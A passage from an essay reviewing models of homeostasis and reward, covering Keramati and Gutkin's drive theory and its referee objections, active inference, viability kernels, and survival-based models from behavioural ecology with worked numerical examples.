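The model requires m to be greater than 1, so a deficit in one need reduces the reward for meeting another. If n is 4 and m is 2, an animal that is three units short of food and has enough water gets a reward of 5 from one unit of food. If it is also four units short of water, its drive falls from √(81 + 256), about 18.4, to √(16 + 256), about 16.5, and the reward is 1.9. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with evidence that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite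 for phosphorus.

A set-point does not by itself make the drive convex. Someone who thinks that badness is distance could also hold that the tenth unit of shortage is as bad as the first. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals avoid risky options because even unlikely severe deviations might be life-threatening, and that evolution may have tuned n, m and the set-point. These are sensible reasons for choosing a convex curve, but they depend on the consequences of deviations.

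### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

The theory's main theorem connects two goals, collecting reward and staying near the set-point. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The reward at step t is Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁, so the discounted total is

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The equation holds because each drive after the first appears twice on the left, once with a minus sign as the end of one step and once with a plus sign as the start of the next. The second appearance counts for slightly less because of the discount, which leaves 1 − γ times the drive, discounted. The sum can go on forever or stop at the set-point. The agent cannot change D₀, so it gets the most reward by making the discounted sum of future drives as small as possible.

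For example, suppose drive equals the gap, γ is 0.9, and an agent goes from three units short to two, then one, then none. Its discounted rewards add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The right-hand side is 3 − 0.1 × (2 + 0.9 × 1), which is also 2.71.

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the right-hand sum disappears. The middle terms cancel, leaving the first drive minus the last, which is why every route in the hill-walk comparison earned the same total. Keramati and Gutkin concluded that animals have to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable.

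The proof is correct, but it uses no facts about bodies. If D were the number of people in the next room, an agent that gained a point whenever someone left and lost one whenever someone came in would, by the same algebra, minimise the discounted number of people there. The theorem shows that rewarding reductions in D makes an agent keep D low, whatever D is. It gives no reason to think that distance from a set-point is what makes a state bad. A supporter of the consequence account could let D be the chance of dying within a year, and the theorem would still hold.

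Yoshida and colleagues mention a link with reward shaping, a technique for giving a learning agent extra rewards along the way without changing which behaviour is best. The link makes it easier to see what the homeostatic agent is working for. Its reward at each step can be split into two parts:

Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = (Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁) − (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁

The discounted sum of the first part is always D₀, so it gives the agent early feedback but doesn't affect how plans rank. The ranking depends only on the second part, a small penalty at every step for the agent's distance from its set-point.

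### Heating a body to 45 °C and back

*eLife* first rejected Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper, then accepted it after an appeal and revisions, and published the referees' reports. One referee objected to the argument about discounting, which treats a trip from 37 °C to 45 °C and back as possible but discouraged by discounting. The referee pointed out that a real animal cannot return from a body temperature of 45 °C.

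The formula discourages the trip, but only slightly. Suppose drive is the distance from 37 °C, γ is 0.9, and heating and cooling take one step each. The reward is −8 for heating and +8 for cooling, which the discount reduces to 7.2. The total is −8 + 7.2 = −0.8.

By comparison, an animal that warms to 38 °C and stays there forever loses 1 at the first step and nothing after that, for a total of −1. Under the formula, a brief visit to a lethal temperature is therefore better than a permanent rise of one degree. If n and m are both 1, so that the drives for heat and hunger add up, the agent would go through a fire to reach food that lowered its hunger drive by one unit for good. The problem is worse for a more patient agent, which loses only 0.08 on the round trip when γ is 0.99.

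A convex drive helps, but not enough. If drive is the square of the distance, the penalty for the trip is 64 − 57.6 = 6.4, still less than the penalty of 9 for being three degrees too warm forever. Raising the exponent further would make the trip look worse, but the penalty would still depend on how many degrees the animal had moved and not on whether it can come back, which is what matters.

Keramati and Gutkin could rightly reply that the fault is in the imagined world, not in the drive. The animal can return from 45 °C only if the modeller includes that transition, and if it dies there, it never collects the 7.2. But the modeller then has to decide what happens to the total after death. If the animal simply stops earning rewards, dying at 45 °C scores −8, the same as living there forever. Dying can even score better than surviving. An animal that is eight units from its set-point, and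 will drift to twelve if it survives, loses another four by staying alive and nothing by dying.

The modeller could instead keep measuring drive after death. If temperature were the only variable, a dead body in a room at 37 °C would have a drive of zero. A supporter of the distance account can add blood oxygen, blood sugar and other variables, and a dead body would be far from most of those set-points. This seems the best version of the view, and it makes death very bad. But exactly how bad depends on the list of variables, the units and the exponents, none of which reflects whether an animal can leave a bad state.

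Keramati and Gutkin responded by adding a section to their paper called "Stepping back from the brink". They accept that an animal cannot recover once its temperature passes 45 °C, and ask how it could learn to avoid such temperatures without first reaching them. An agent that starts by moving at random is unlikely to go far in one direction, since the chance of three steps the same way is one in eight. Whenever it returns to a state it has already left, it remembers that moving outwards was punishing, so it gradually becomes more likely to turn back. In their simulations, agents stayed within a limit this way.

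This explains how an animal might avoid lethal temperatures without knowing about death, as long as it changes its state in small steps and the drive rises steadily. It would not help an animal that could kill itself in a single step, such as by eating a poisonous berry. It also does not answer the referee's objection, because the agent avoids 45 °C for the same reason it avoids 39 °C, and the penalty for the round trip would still be only 0.8.

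The referee also thought that animals discount the future because the future is uncertain, and that the paper's explanation solved a problem "that only arises in the proposed formalism". In reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation. Discounting is necessary only because the theory defines reward as a change in drive. If the agent instead received a penalty equal to its current drive at every step, the trip to 45 °C would have a total penalty of 8 without discounting.

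### Other objections and the replies

The *eLife* editors asked how the theory could be right when people overeat and take drugs. Keramati and Gutkin added a model of overeating in which very tasty food brings an extra reward, T, whatever the agent's state. If drive is the squared distance from the set-point and each meal has size K, the agent behaves exactly as if its set-point were T/(2K) units higher. For meals of 5 units and a T of 20, the shift is two units. They note that the agent would behave the same way if it underestimated its own energy level by two units.

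One problem for the distance account is that an animal's eating doesn't show how far it is from its set-point. An animal might eat too much because the food tastes good, because its set-point has risen, or because it misjudges how full it is. On the distance account, its state is bad in the first and third cases and fine in the second. Since the animal eats the same way in all three, an observer would have to find the set-point in the body to tell how badly off it is.

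Another referee, who wrote as the author of the free energy principle, objected that the modeller can adjust the exponents n and m and the discount factor. A normative theory is supposed to show that behaviour is optimal by some standard, and adjusting these parameters changes the standard. The referee who raised the 45 °C case likewise suspected that the results came from fine-tuning and doubted that anyone could prove the theory wrong.

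Keramati and Gutkin replied that they had set the parameters using the first part of each data set and then predicted the rest. They said the main patterns hold for a wide range of parameter values. The revised paper lists five predictions. One is that a large enough portion of food should be punishing, because it takes the animal past its set-point. Another is that an animal facing two events, one that reduces its deviation from the set-point and one that increases it, will choose to have the helpful one first.

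These replies deal with the worry about testing, because the theory would be wrong about animals if they behaved otherwise. But a formula can predict behaviour well without being the right measure of how bad a state is. Fitting n and m to an animal's choices shows how strongly the animal avoids large deviations, which may be more or less strongly than their badness warrants.

A referee in the second round objected to the paper's claim to prove that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are two sides of the same coin. The paper had assumed this connection by defining reward as a reduction in distance from the set-point. The referee also noted that sexual rewards fall outside the model. In response, the revised abstract added the words "Within this framework". This small change matters because the theorem no longer appears to be a discovery about what reward is.

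The referee who raised the 45 °C case also questioned whether set-points exist, calling the distance between a body's state and its set-point a "convenient fiction". Keramati and Gutkin answered that a set-point can stand for the level at which a body settles when opposing processes balance. They argued that any such system has an energy function that is lowest at this level and equivalent to the drive.

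The model cell of Barandiaran and Egbert is a useful test of this answer. With food at 1.4, its chemistry settles either at about 7.57 or at 0, which is death. An energy function that fits the cell's equation is

E = 0.45[A]⁴/24 − 1.4[A]³/6 + [A]²/2

where [A] is the amount of metabolic chemicals. The cell always moves downhill on this curve. E is about −11 at the healthy level, rises to a peak of about 0.46 at 1.76, and falls again to 0 at death. A cell that starts at 1.5 therefore goes downhill as it dies, and E falls by about 0.43. If a fall in E were a reward, the cell would earn a reward for dying.

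Keramati and Gutkin's drive has one lowest point and rises in every direction from it, so it cannot match this curve. Their equivalence works near the healthy level, where the body tends to return after a disturbance. It fails for a body that can also settle into death, as every animal's can.

*The Homeostatic Logic of Reward* (Morville, Friston and colleagues, 2018) similarly argued that theories of homeostatic control based on engineering and reinforcement learning rest on implausible assumptions: circular definitions, "unprincipled drive functions" and a failure to allow for changing environments. The second complaint is the most relevant here, because the idea of a set-point doesn't determine the shape of the drive function, and that shape determines how an animal should weigh a small certain harm against a large unlikely one.

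The circularity is easier to see when people apply the theory beyond the body. In 2019, Juechems and Summerfield proposed in *Where does value come from?* that people also have set-points for things such as money, moral worth and professional status. A student who wants to be a lawyer would find studying rewarding because it brings that goal closer. Juechems and Summerfield write that in ordinary reinforcement learning, people choose goals for the reward they expect. But that explanation is circular if reward is progress towards a goal. They admit that they do not know how people set their goals.

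They think it is safe to assume that the set-points for hunger and thirst are innate. That assumption removes the circularity, but it does not justify the set-points. For example, a student born wanting to be a lawyer could still ask whether being a lawyer was good.

### One-sided drives, moving targets and survival limits

The original drive treats deviations above and below the set-point alike, so a body temperature of 29 °C is as bad as one of 45 °C. But people have survived cooling to 29 °C and below. One fix is to use a different curve on each side of the set-point. The simplest version is a one-sided drive, which counts a shortage and ignores a surplus.

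*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that collects apples. Its stock is a running total that starts at −3, and each apple adds 1. If the agent's final score is −|x|, where x is the stock at the end, it does best to collect exactly three apples. The paper also uses the function min(x, 0), which equals x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, but it does so to limit the worst losses, not in the apple example. If both functions were applied to the apples, a fourth apple would lower the score under −|x| but not under min(x, 0).

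One-sided drives suit stores that an animal can safely overfill, but they don't suit water or temperature, where both too much and too little can harm the animal. A modeller has to know what happens to animals on each side of the set-point to decide which side to count and how steeply badness should rise with distance. The repaired curve is more accurate because it follows the harm more closely.

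A second repair lets the target move. In theories of allostasis, the body changes its set-points to prepare for what is coming. For instance, a mammal might raise its target temperature before a cold night. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that set-points that change with experience could also help explain drug tolerance and obesity.

A model with a fixed set-point can explain some preparation. Suppose that a cold spell is about to lower an animal's temperature by 3 °C for one step, and that shivering beforehand would raise it by 1 °C. If the animal does nothing, its gap from the set-point is 0 and then 3. If it shivers early, the gap is 1 and then 2. If drive is the square of the gap and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the total discounted drive is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for doing nothing and 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 for shivering early, so the animal should shiver early. If drive were just the gap, the totals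 would be 2.7 and 2.8, and the animal should wait for the cold.

If the target can move, the same animal is not too warm at 38 °C once it has raised its target to 38 °C. This description is reasonable as long as the target moves to a level that will help. But a drug user's body may also move its targets, so that it needs the drug to reach them. Calling such a move a mistake requires a standard other than distance from the target, as it does for a body-fat set-point that is too high. The obvious standard is the move's consequences.

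The third repair is to add death to the model. *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control* (Hulme, Morville and Gutkin, 2019) reviews the challenges to homeostatic reinforcement learning and suggests that survival constraints could avoid them. The suggestion comes partly from Gutkin, one of the theory's two originators. A survival constraint is a condition that the agent's plans must meet, such as keeping its temperature below 45 °C or its chance of death below some level.

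This repair deals with the round trip directly by ruling it out, however little it increases drive. But no set-point determines how much weight survival should have. Suppose the modeller uses a penalty, P, for dying, and drive equals distance, so that being one degree too warm forever has a total badness of 1. An agent that could avoid the heat by taking a one in a thousand risk of immediate death would take the risk if P were less than 1,000, and would put up with the heat if P were more.

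The modeller could avoid choosing P by ranking survival first and letting the agent consider its drive only when two plans are equally safe. But two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk, so distance from the set-point would rarely affect the choice. Keramati and Gutkin accept a similar ranking when they discuss the limits of their theory. They write that, from an evolutionary point of view, stability and survival may be means to reproduction, and a parent may sacrifice both for its young.

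### Replacing the target with expected states

Hulme and colleagues also suggest active inference, the part of the free energy principle that deals with action, as do Morville and colleagues. In this theory, an agent's brain predicts what its senses will report, and the agent acts to make those predictions come true rather than to seek reward. It can also remove a mismatch by changing the prediction.

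*Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) describes how this would work for hunger. The brain expects a certain level of glucose in the blood. Simple reflexes can correct some errors of this kind without planning. The brain's prediction acts as the set-point, and the correction stops when the body's signal matches it. But reflexes cannot find food, and glucose rises only some time after a meal. So the brain also learns that a burger in the mouth predicts more glucose later. It then predicts the sensations of eating, and the animal eats to make that prediction come true.

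In active inference, the target is a probability distribution over internal states. The badness of a state is its surprise, −ln p, where p is the probability of finding that kind of animal in that state, so improbable states have high surprise. The agent tries to keep its surprise low over the long run.

Suppose that a species' body temperature follows a bell curve centred on 37 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Compared with 37 °C, a temperature of 38 °C has an extra surprise of 2, and 45 °C has an extra surprise of 128. The second is 64 times the first, as it would be with a squared drive. For a bell curve, surprise is the squared distance from the centre times a constant, plus another constant. Keramati and Gutkin make the more general point that drive and surprise are equivalent if the probability of each state is proportional to e^(−D), where D is the drive.

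With a distribution, the modeller can measure how temperature and water content vary in healthy animals, and use the results to decide how many degrees off target are as bad as a litre of water off target. The curve can also be lopsided if animals are found below 37 °C more often than above it. This partly answers the complaint about free exponents. Keramati and Gutkin do not take full advantage of it, though, because they assume a distribution with the same n and m as their drive instead of deriving the drive from a measured distribution.

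However, improbable states need not be bad. Suppose almost every animal in a population has worms. An animal that gets rid of its worms is then in an unusual state, and by this measure it is worse off than the rest. In a long famine, hunger is normal, so a well-fed animal has higher surprise than a hungry one. A modeller could exclude sick and starving animals when measuring the distribution, but would first need to know which animals those were.

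Supporters of active inference usually mean a different distribution. Pezzulo and colleagues write that an organism's prior expectations encode the evolutionary value of its states, so an animal in a famine can still expect to be well fed, because having food was good for its ancestors. On this reading, 45 °C is improbable because animals that reached it died and left no more descendants. This gives sensible answers about worms and famine. But the probabilities then reflect what different states did to the animals in them, and those effects explain why some states count as bad.

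The trip to 45 °C leads to the same conclusion. Averaged over 1,000 steps, a single step at 45 °C adds 0.128 per step to the animal's surprise, while staying at 38 °C adds 2. If the agent believes it can come back, it should still prefer the trip. If it believes the heat will kill it, and that its body will then cool to 20 °C and stay there, it expects an extra surprise of 578 at every later step and will avoid the trip. Active inference can therefore give the right answer only if the agent knows that the heat will kill it.

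A body temperature of 20 °C is improbable for a living mammal but expected for a dead one. A supporter can fairly say that improbability still has a role, since it is why the later steps count as bad. But judging the temperature by the standards of living mammals already assumes that the animal should be alive.

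## Models that derive badness from the chance of survival

A modeller who assumes that an animal should stay alive does not also have to assume a set-point. How bad a state is can depend instead on how likely an animal in that state is to die. Biologists and mathematicians have built models of this kind since the 1950s, and the most developed ones calculate the set-point.

### Survival limits and the point of no return

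In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted a definition of survival that an experimenter could apply. He observed that the difference between a live horse and a dead one is obvious, but thought it should have an objective definition too. He proposed that an animal stays alive as long as certain variables stay within limits that depend on its species. Shortening a man's hair from four inches to one has little effect, but if his systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure at each heartbeat) drops from 120 mm Hg to 30, he soon dies.

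Ashby called variables like blood pressure essential variables. They are closely linked, so a large change in one eventually leads to large changes in the others. When a rat's pulse stops, its breathing stops, its body cools to room temperature and bacteria multiply in its tissues. To find the essential variables of a species, Ashby suggested starting its members in many different states and watching which large disturbances fade away and which grow until the animal has turned into something very different.

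This definition has limits but no set-point, and the experimenter finds out which variables matter by seeing what follows when they change. However, the definition treats all states inside the limits alike, even if one of them leads straight to death. In the lake world, an agent with six units of water is alive, but if it is six steps from the lake, it will not get there in time.

Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, deals with this problem. Let K be the set of all states within the limits. The viability kernel is the part of K from which at least one course of action keeps the agent inside K forever. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Viability Kernel Approximation*, write it as

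Viab(K) = {x ∈ K | ∃u, ∀t ≥ 0, φ(t, x, u) ∈ K}

Here x is the starting state, u is a plan of action, and φ(t, x, u) is the state the agent reaches at time t if it follows that plan. The formula picks out every starting state x from which some plan (∃u) keeps the agent within the limits at every later time (∀t ≥ 0).

Suppose the agent in the lake world never slips and loses one unit of water at every step, even when it stands still. The kernel then contains every state in which the agent has more units of water than steps left to the lake. An agent three steps away with four units is inside the kernel, because it can reach the lake and stay there drinking. An agent six steps away with six units has more water but is outside the kernel.

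Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Restoring Viability*, point out that an arbitrary set of states need not be viable. One remedy is to shrink the set to its kernel. For an animal, this means replacing the limits at which it dies with the tighter limits at which its death becomes unavoidable. A mammal that has passed 45 °C and cannot recover is outside the kernel even while it is still alive. The kernel therefore excludes the round trip to 45 °C that the drive formula barely penalized.

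No animal lives forever, so the viability kernel of any real animal is strictly empty. A related set, the capture basin, avoids this problem because it contains the states from which an agent can stay viable until it reaches a target (Aubin et al., 2011, *Viability and Capturability*). For an animal, the target might be the next breeding season.

A more serious limitation is that every state is either in the kernel or out of it. If the lake agent slips on one move in five, its chance of reaching the lake from three steps away is 51% with four units of water and 94% with six. Both states are in the kernel if survival only has to be possible, and neither is if survival has to be guaranteed. Either way, the kernel can't show that having four units is much worse than having six.

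### What a meal is worth to a vole

Behavioural ecologists brought chance into the calculation. *On Reward Function for Survival* traces the approach to Sibly and McFarland, who suggested in 1976 that animals behave as if they were minimising a cost derived from fitness (roughly, success in leaving descendants). In 1986, McNamara and Houston in Britain and Mangel and Clark in North America published state-dependent models. Mangel recalls in *Ectotherms in Changing Environments. A State Variable Approach* that the two pairs' papers came out almost simultaneously.

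Houston and McNamara (1988), in *A framework for the functional analysis of behaviour*, observe that an action that produces no offspring itself, such as eating, can still help an animal reproduce by changing its state. To measure such an action's contribution, they assign a value to each state at the end of some period, according to how well the animal can expect to reproduce from there, and then work backwards from those values.

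The main quantity is reproductive value, V(x), the number of surviving offspring that an animal with energy reserves x can expect from now on. A dead animal has a reproductive value of 0. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, describe a vole that must decide whether to leave cover for an item of food. If it stays where it is, it is safe but uses up one unit of energy. If it goes out, a predator kills it with probability z, and otherwise it gains e units and uses one. It should go out if

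V(x + e − 1) − V(x − 1) > z V(x + e − 1)

The left-hand side is the number of extra offspring the vole would gain from the food. The right-hand side is the risk of death multiplied by the number of offspring the vole would lose by dying.

If a hungry vole can expect one offspring without the food and three with it, it should go out unless the risk of death is above about 67%. If a well-fed vole can expect 5 offspring without the food and 5.5 with it, it should stay under cover at any risk above about 9%. McNamara and colleagues show that when each extra unit of reserves adds less to V than the last, there is a critical level of reserves below which the vole should go out and above which it should stay under cover. This level is lower when the predator is more dangerous. It resembles a set-point, but it depends on the vole's circumstances.

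Because V measures food and danger in the same units, the modeller does not have to decide how much hunger is as bad as the danger from a hawk. Ecologists call such a measure a common currency, and Houston, Fromhage and McNamara (2024) use one in *A general framework for modelling trade‐offs in adaptive behaviour* to model energy, injury, death and reproduction together.

The animal's attitude to risk also follows from its situation. A small bird that needs 10 units of energy at dusk to survive the night might have 6 units and time for one more trip. One feeding place offers 3 units for certain, and the other offers either 6 or nothing, with an even chance of each. If the bird chooses the first, it ends up with 9 units and dies. If it chooses the second, it has a 50% chance of survival.

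A bird that minimised its squared distance from 10 would nevertheless choose the reliable place, where the squared distance would be 1, compared with an average of 10 for the gamble. It would make the same choice if any surplus above 10 counted as zero distance, because the gamble's average would only fall to 8.

McNamara and colleagues report that the data do not support these models' prediction that animals short of food will prefer risk. They suggest that an animal in a laboratory cannot know that its options will stay the same or that no predator will appear, and that its behaviour evolved in a richer environment. This may be right, but it is an after-the-fact explanation that makes the theory harder to test. The calculation is still a correct measure of how bad it is to have 9 units at dusk, because the bird dies whatever it prefers.

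### Four levels of water

A small example shows how a set-point can arise from survival odds. An animal's water reserve can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the animal dies if it reaches 0. Each day the reserve rises by one, up to a maximum of 4, with probability p, and otherwise falls by one. An animal that begins the day at 4 is heavy and slow, so it has an extra 10% risk of dying that day.

Backward induction starts at the end of the period. With no days to go, the animal's chance of surviving the period is 1 if it is alive and 0 if it is dead. The chances for each earlier day follow from those for the day after. If Vₙ(x) is the chance of surviving n more days from level x, then for levels 1 to 3

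Vₙ₊₁(x) = p Vₙ(x + 1) + (1 − p) Vₙ(x − 1)

and for level 4

Vₙ₊₁(4) = 0.9 × [p Vₙ(4) + (1 − p) Vₙ(3)]

The table gives the results for a dry climate, in which p is 0.5, and a wet one, in which p is 0.9.

| Climate | Days to go | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| Dry | 2 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.950 | 0.855 |
| Dry | 3 | 0.375 | 0.725 | 0.803 | 0.812 |
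| Wet | 1 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| Wet | 2 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.819 |
| Wet | 3 | 0.891 | 0.909 | 0.836 | 0.745 |

(For instance, an animal at level 2 in the dry climate with three days to go has an even chance of moving to level 3, from which its two-day chance is 0.95, or to level 1, from which it is 0.5. The average is 0.725.)

Over three days, the best level is 4 in the dry climate and 2 in the wet one. A full reserve is worth the risk from predators when water is scarce, but when water is plentiful, the animal will probably find more the next day, so a large reserve mostly slows it down. In the wet climate, even level 1, where one bad day would kill the animal, is better than level 3, because an animal at level 3 will probably be at level 4 the next day.

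Suppose someone offers the animal one extra drink before the three days begin, which would raise its level by one. It should accept at levels 1, 2 and 3 in the dry climate, but only at level 1 in the wet climate. An observer would conclude that the animal had a set-point of 4 in the dry climate and 2 in the wet one. The modeller supplied neither number, only the chance of finding water, the size of the reserve, the level at which the animal dies and the extra risk at level 4.

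If that extra risk disappeared, level 4 would be best in the wet climate too, since an animal that started there could not run out of water within three days. McNamara and colleagues make a similar argument about the fat of small birds in winter. If the dangers a bird faces did not depend on its fat, it would have no long-term reason to stay below its maximum fat. Birds do stay below it, probably because a fat bird uses more energy to fly, so it has to feed longer in the open, and because it is worse at escaping. If this theory is right, birds should carry less fat when there are more predators. *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management* links a fall in shorebirds' winter fat to the recovery of birds of prey.

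Other models use the same method with more ways to die or more ways to save energy. In *Adaptive temperature regulation in the little bird in winter*, a bird of 10 to 13 grams can forage, rest or let its body cool to save energy, and the backward calculation finds the best sequence. The model therefore derives the bird's best body temperature as well as its best level of fat. *Costs of Foraging Predispose Animals to Obesity-Related Mortality* looks for the level of fat that minimises total deaths from starvation, predators and obesity in an environment where gluts of food are rare and short. The best level can change when food becomes plentiful, which gives a reason to call a body-fat set-point too high without appealing to another set-point.

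The models also give a reason not to judge how bad starvation is by how many animals starve. McNamara and colleagues note that when birds carry the best amount of fat, far fewer of them starve than are killed by predators. At this level, a little more fat would lower the risk of starvation by as much as it would raise the risk of predation, but the total risks can be very different. Starvation may be rare because animals do so much to avoid it.

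A weakness of the water example is that the answer depends on the number of days. Over four days in the dry climate, level 3 is better than level 4, by 0.769 to 0.727. Over five days, level 4 is better again, and over a very long period the two are almost equal. In the wet climate, level 2 remains the best. McNamara and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the relative values of different reserves settle into a fixed pattern as the period grows longer, and no longer depend on the number of days left or on what happens at the end. Their calculations suggest that about two weeks is usually long enough for a small bird. So a supporter of the consequence account does not always have to pick an arbitrary period, although one hard night still requires a different calculation from a whole winter.

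### A separate distance function for each climate

A fixed distance function cannot fit both climates because it gives only one ranking of the animal's water levels. From best to worst, the three-day ranking is 4, 3, 2, 1 in the dry climate and 2, 1, 3, 4 in the wet one.

A supporter of the distance account can reply that the function can differ between climates. They can define the badness of a level as the best level's survival chance minus that level's own. For levels 1 to 4, the badness is then 0.437, 0.087, 0.010 and 0 in the dry climate, and 0.018, 0, 0.073 and 0.164 in the wet one. Each function is zero at its set-point and rises as the animal moves away from it.

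An agent that minimises the expected shortfall will make the same choices as one that maximises its chance of survival, even among gambles, because the shortfall and the chance of survival always add up to the same number. In a stable climate, nobody could tell the two agents apart by observing their behaviour.

The two accounts still differ in what they explain. The fitted functions are zero at 4 and 2 because those levels give the best chance of survival. They also follow survival in other ways. In the wet climate, levels 1 and 3 are equally far from the set-point of 2, but the shortfall is four times as large at level 3, a difference that distance alone doesn't capture.

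The accounts also differ when the environment changes. In a climate halfway between the two, with p at 0.7, level 2 gives a survival chance of 0.861 and level 3 gives 0.859, so level 2 is slightly better, although averaging the two set-points would give level 3. A modeller could not get this answer from the two fitted functions and would have to calculate the survival odds again. An animal that moved from the wet climate to the dry one but kept its old function would refuse an extra drink at level 2, leaving it with a 0.725 chance of surviving three days instead of 0.803.

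To do better, the animal has to find out that the climate has changed. In *Trust your gut*, Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018) studied how much this knowledge helps. Their simulated forager had to survive 2,000 time steps, or about 100 days of winter if a step is an hour. Good and bad spells lasted 100 steps on average. When the forager searched as hard as it could, it had a 70% chance of finding food at each step in a good spell and a 30% chance in a bad one. Foraging harder and carrying larger reserves both exposed it to more predators.

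One type of forager used Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, to estimate the state of the food supply from its successes and failures. Another type kept no record and responded only to its current reserves. Their chances of survival differed by 0.04% at the baseline settings and by less than 1% in most others. Low reserves are evidence that food has been scarce, so an animal that responds to its reserves is also responding indirectly to the food supply. The simpler rule did noticeably worse when good and bad spells lasted only about 20 steps and differed very greatly.

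This result supports the view that animals regulate themselves by checking their own internal levels, because a fixed response to those levels can keep an animal alive almost as well as sophisticated learning. But Higginson and colleagues found the best response by minimising the death rate, so the animal's chance of survival still explains why the response has the shape it does.

### Allostasis

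In allostasis, the body prepares for coming demands, so the best state can be an unusual one rather than the normal resting state. Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2021), in *Interoception as modeling, allostasis as control*, give the example of dodgeball. When a person is at rest, a reflex slows the heart if blood pressure rises. During the game, muscles need more oxygen and glucose, so blood pressure and heart rate both have to rise. A player whose blood flow stayed at its resting level would quickly tire and be unable to move.

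In the water example, allostasis would mean drinking up to level 4 on the last wet day before a dry spell. The animal would then be two units above its set-point for the wet climate, but at the best level for the next three days.

Cannon's observation that some variables move freely within limits also fits this theory, and Sennesh and colleagues call such limits a "settling range". With one day to go in the water example, levels 2 and 3 form a simple settling range because they are equally safe in both climates. An animal that spent energy moving from one to the other would gain nothing that day.

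Sennesh and colleagues use control theory, in which a controller steers a system along a reference trajectory, a target that changes over time. A supporter of the distance account can measure badness as distance from this trajectory. But the trajectory depends on what the muscles need in order to work, so the target blood pressure is high during a game and lower an hour afterwards.

Sennesh and colleagues hold that the brain's most basic task is to make the body use energy efficiently, so the consequence that matters in this theory is also not quite survival. Efficiency usually helps an animal survive, but a wasteful sprint can be the best response to a predator, so a theory based on efficiency needs to include what the energy is for.

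### Survival as a reward

Backward induction requires a model of the world that gives the probability of every transition. Many learning agents start without such a model and have only the rewards they receive to learn from. In *On Reward Function for Survival*, Naoto Yoshida asks which reward would teach such an agent to stay alive.

An agent survives a sequence of steps only if it survives each of them, so its chance along a given path is the product of the chances at each step. Learning agents add rewards up instead of multiplying them. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which suggests the reward

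r(t) = ln P(alive at t + 1 | state at t)

A step with no risk of death has a reward of 0, and a step with a 50% risk has a reward of −0.69. Every reward is zero or negative, so the agent never gets a positive reward for eating. It eats because eating makes its later rewards less negative. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Yoshida replaces the sharp edge of the viability zone with a survival chance that falls gradually and never reaches zero.

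The test took place on a grid of nine squares containing one food object and one poisonous object. The agent did not know at first which was which. Its battery could hold up to 100 units, lost one at each step and gained five from food. Its chance of surviving a step with battery level E was

exp(−(E − 60)²/1000)

and eating the poison halved that chance. The survival chance was therefore 100% at a level of 60, about 90% at 50 and about 41% at 30. Agents that acted at random survived no more than about 25 steps. With training, Yoshida's agents learned to keep the battery at around 60 and to leave the poison alone.

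The logarithm of this survival chance is −(E − 60)²/1000. Using it as the reward penalizes the squared distance from 60, so the survival calculation sets the exponent at 2. It also puts poison and hunger on one scale. Eating the poison halves the chance of survival, which lowers the logarithm by 0.69, so it is as bad as having a battery level about 26 units away from 60.

The derivation is less impressive than it looks because Yoshida chose a survival curve that peaks at 60. If the agent had been equally safe at every level from 20 to 90, the reward would have been flat across that range, with no single target. The distance formula is right for a body whose danger happens to rise with distance from one level.

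The reward for a single step also may not show which level is best. In the water example, levels 2 and 3 both have a one-day survival chance of 1, so both have a reward of 0 in either climate. They differ only in the value function, which includes the later days.

Yoshida proves that the agent maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of its chance of survival, which is not quite the same as maximising the chance. Suppose that one plan gives a 50% chance of survival, and another leads with equal probability to a situation with a 90% chance or one with a 20% chance. The second plan gives a better chance overall, 55%, but its average logarithm is −0.86, compared with −0.69 for the first, so the agent chooses the first. The reward therefore makes the agent more cautious than one that maximised its chance of survival.

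### Whether survival and offspring are good for the animal

State-dependent models show how a present state can be bad because of its later effects, but not that these effects are what matters to the animal. A mule, for instance, cannot normally breed. If reproductive value counts only an animal's own offspring, the mule's is zero whether it has plenty of water or is about to die of thirst. Dehydration would then not be bad for the mule, which is hard to believe.

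Reproduction can also conflict with a long life. In *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain*, a simulated animal divides its time between finding food, which protects it from starvation, and activities such as courting mates. The best strategy is the one that produces the most offspring over the animal's lifetime, and it can involve a higher risk of starvation. Natural selection may favour this strategy, but that does not settle whether the animal is better off.

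Behavioural ecologists can fairly answer that they are explaining why animals behave as they do, not measuring welfare. McNamara and colleagues add that the explanation is only approximate, because natural selection does not always maximise fitness and animals tend to follow simple rules that can fail in unusual conditions. For example, birds that prefer to incubate the largest egg may try to sit on objects too big to be eggs.

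A supporter of the consequence account could drop reproduction and count only survival. This gives a sensible answer about the mule. But a vole in a small cage, with constant water and no hawks, might be more likely to survive the winter than any wild vole, and few people would conclude that it must be in a better state. Counting only survival also gives no reason to bring water to the patient who will die tomorrow.

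Backward induction works with any final payoff, so the mathematics does not require either choice. A modeller could instead count days without pain, or the animal's health at the end of the winter, and derive a set-point from that, which might well be different. The method explains how value passes from later states to earlier ones, but the modeller still has to say which later states are worth reaching, and the regress about organisation arises again there. A payoff that was useful for almost any goal would leave less to the modeller's choice, and the ability to act is an obvious candidate.

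## Models that derive badness from lost control over the future

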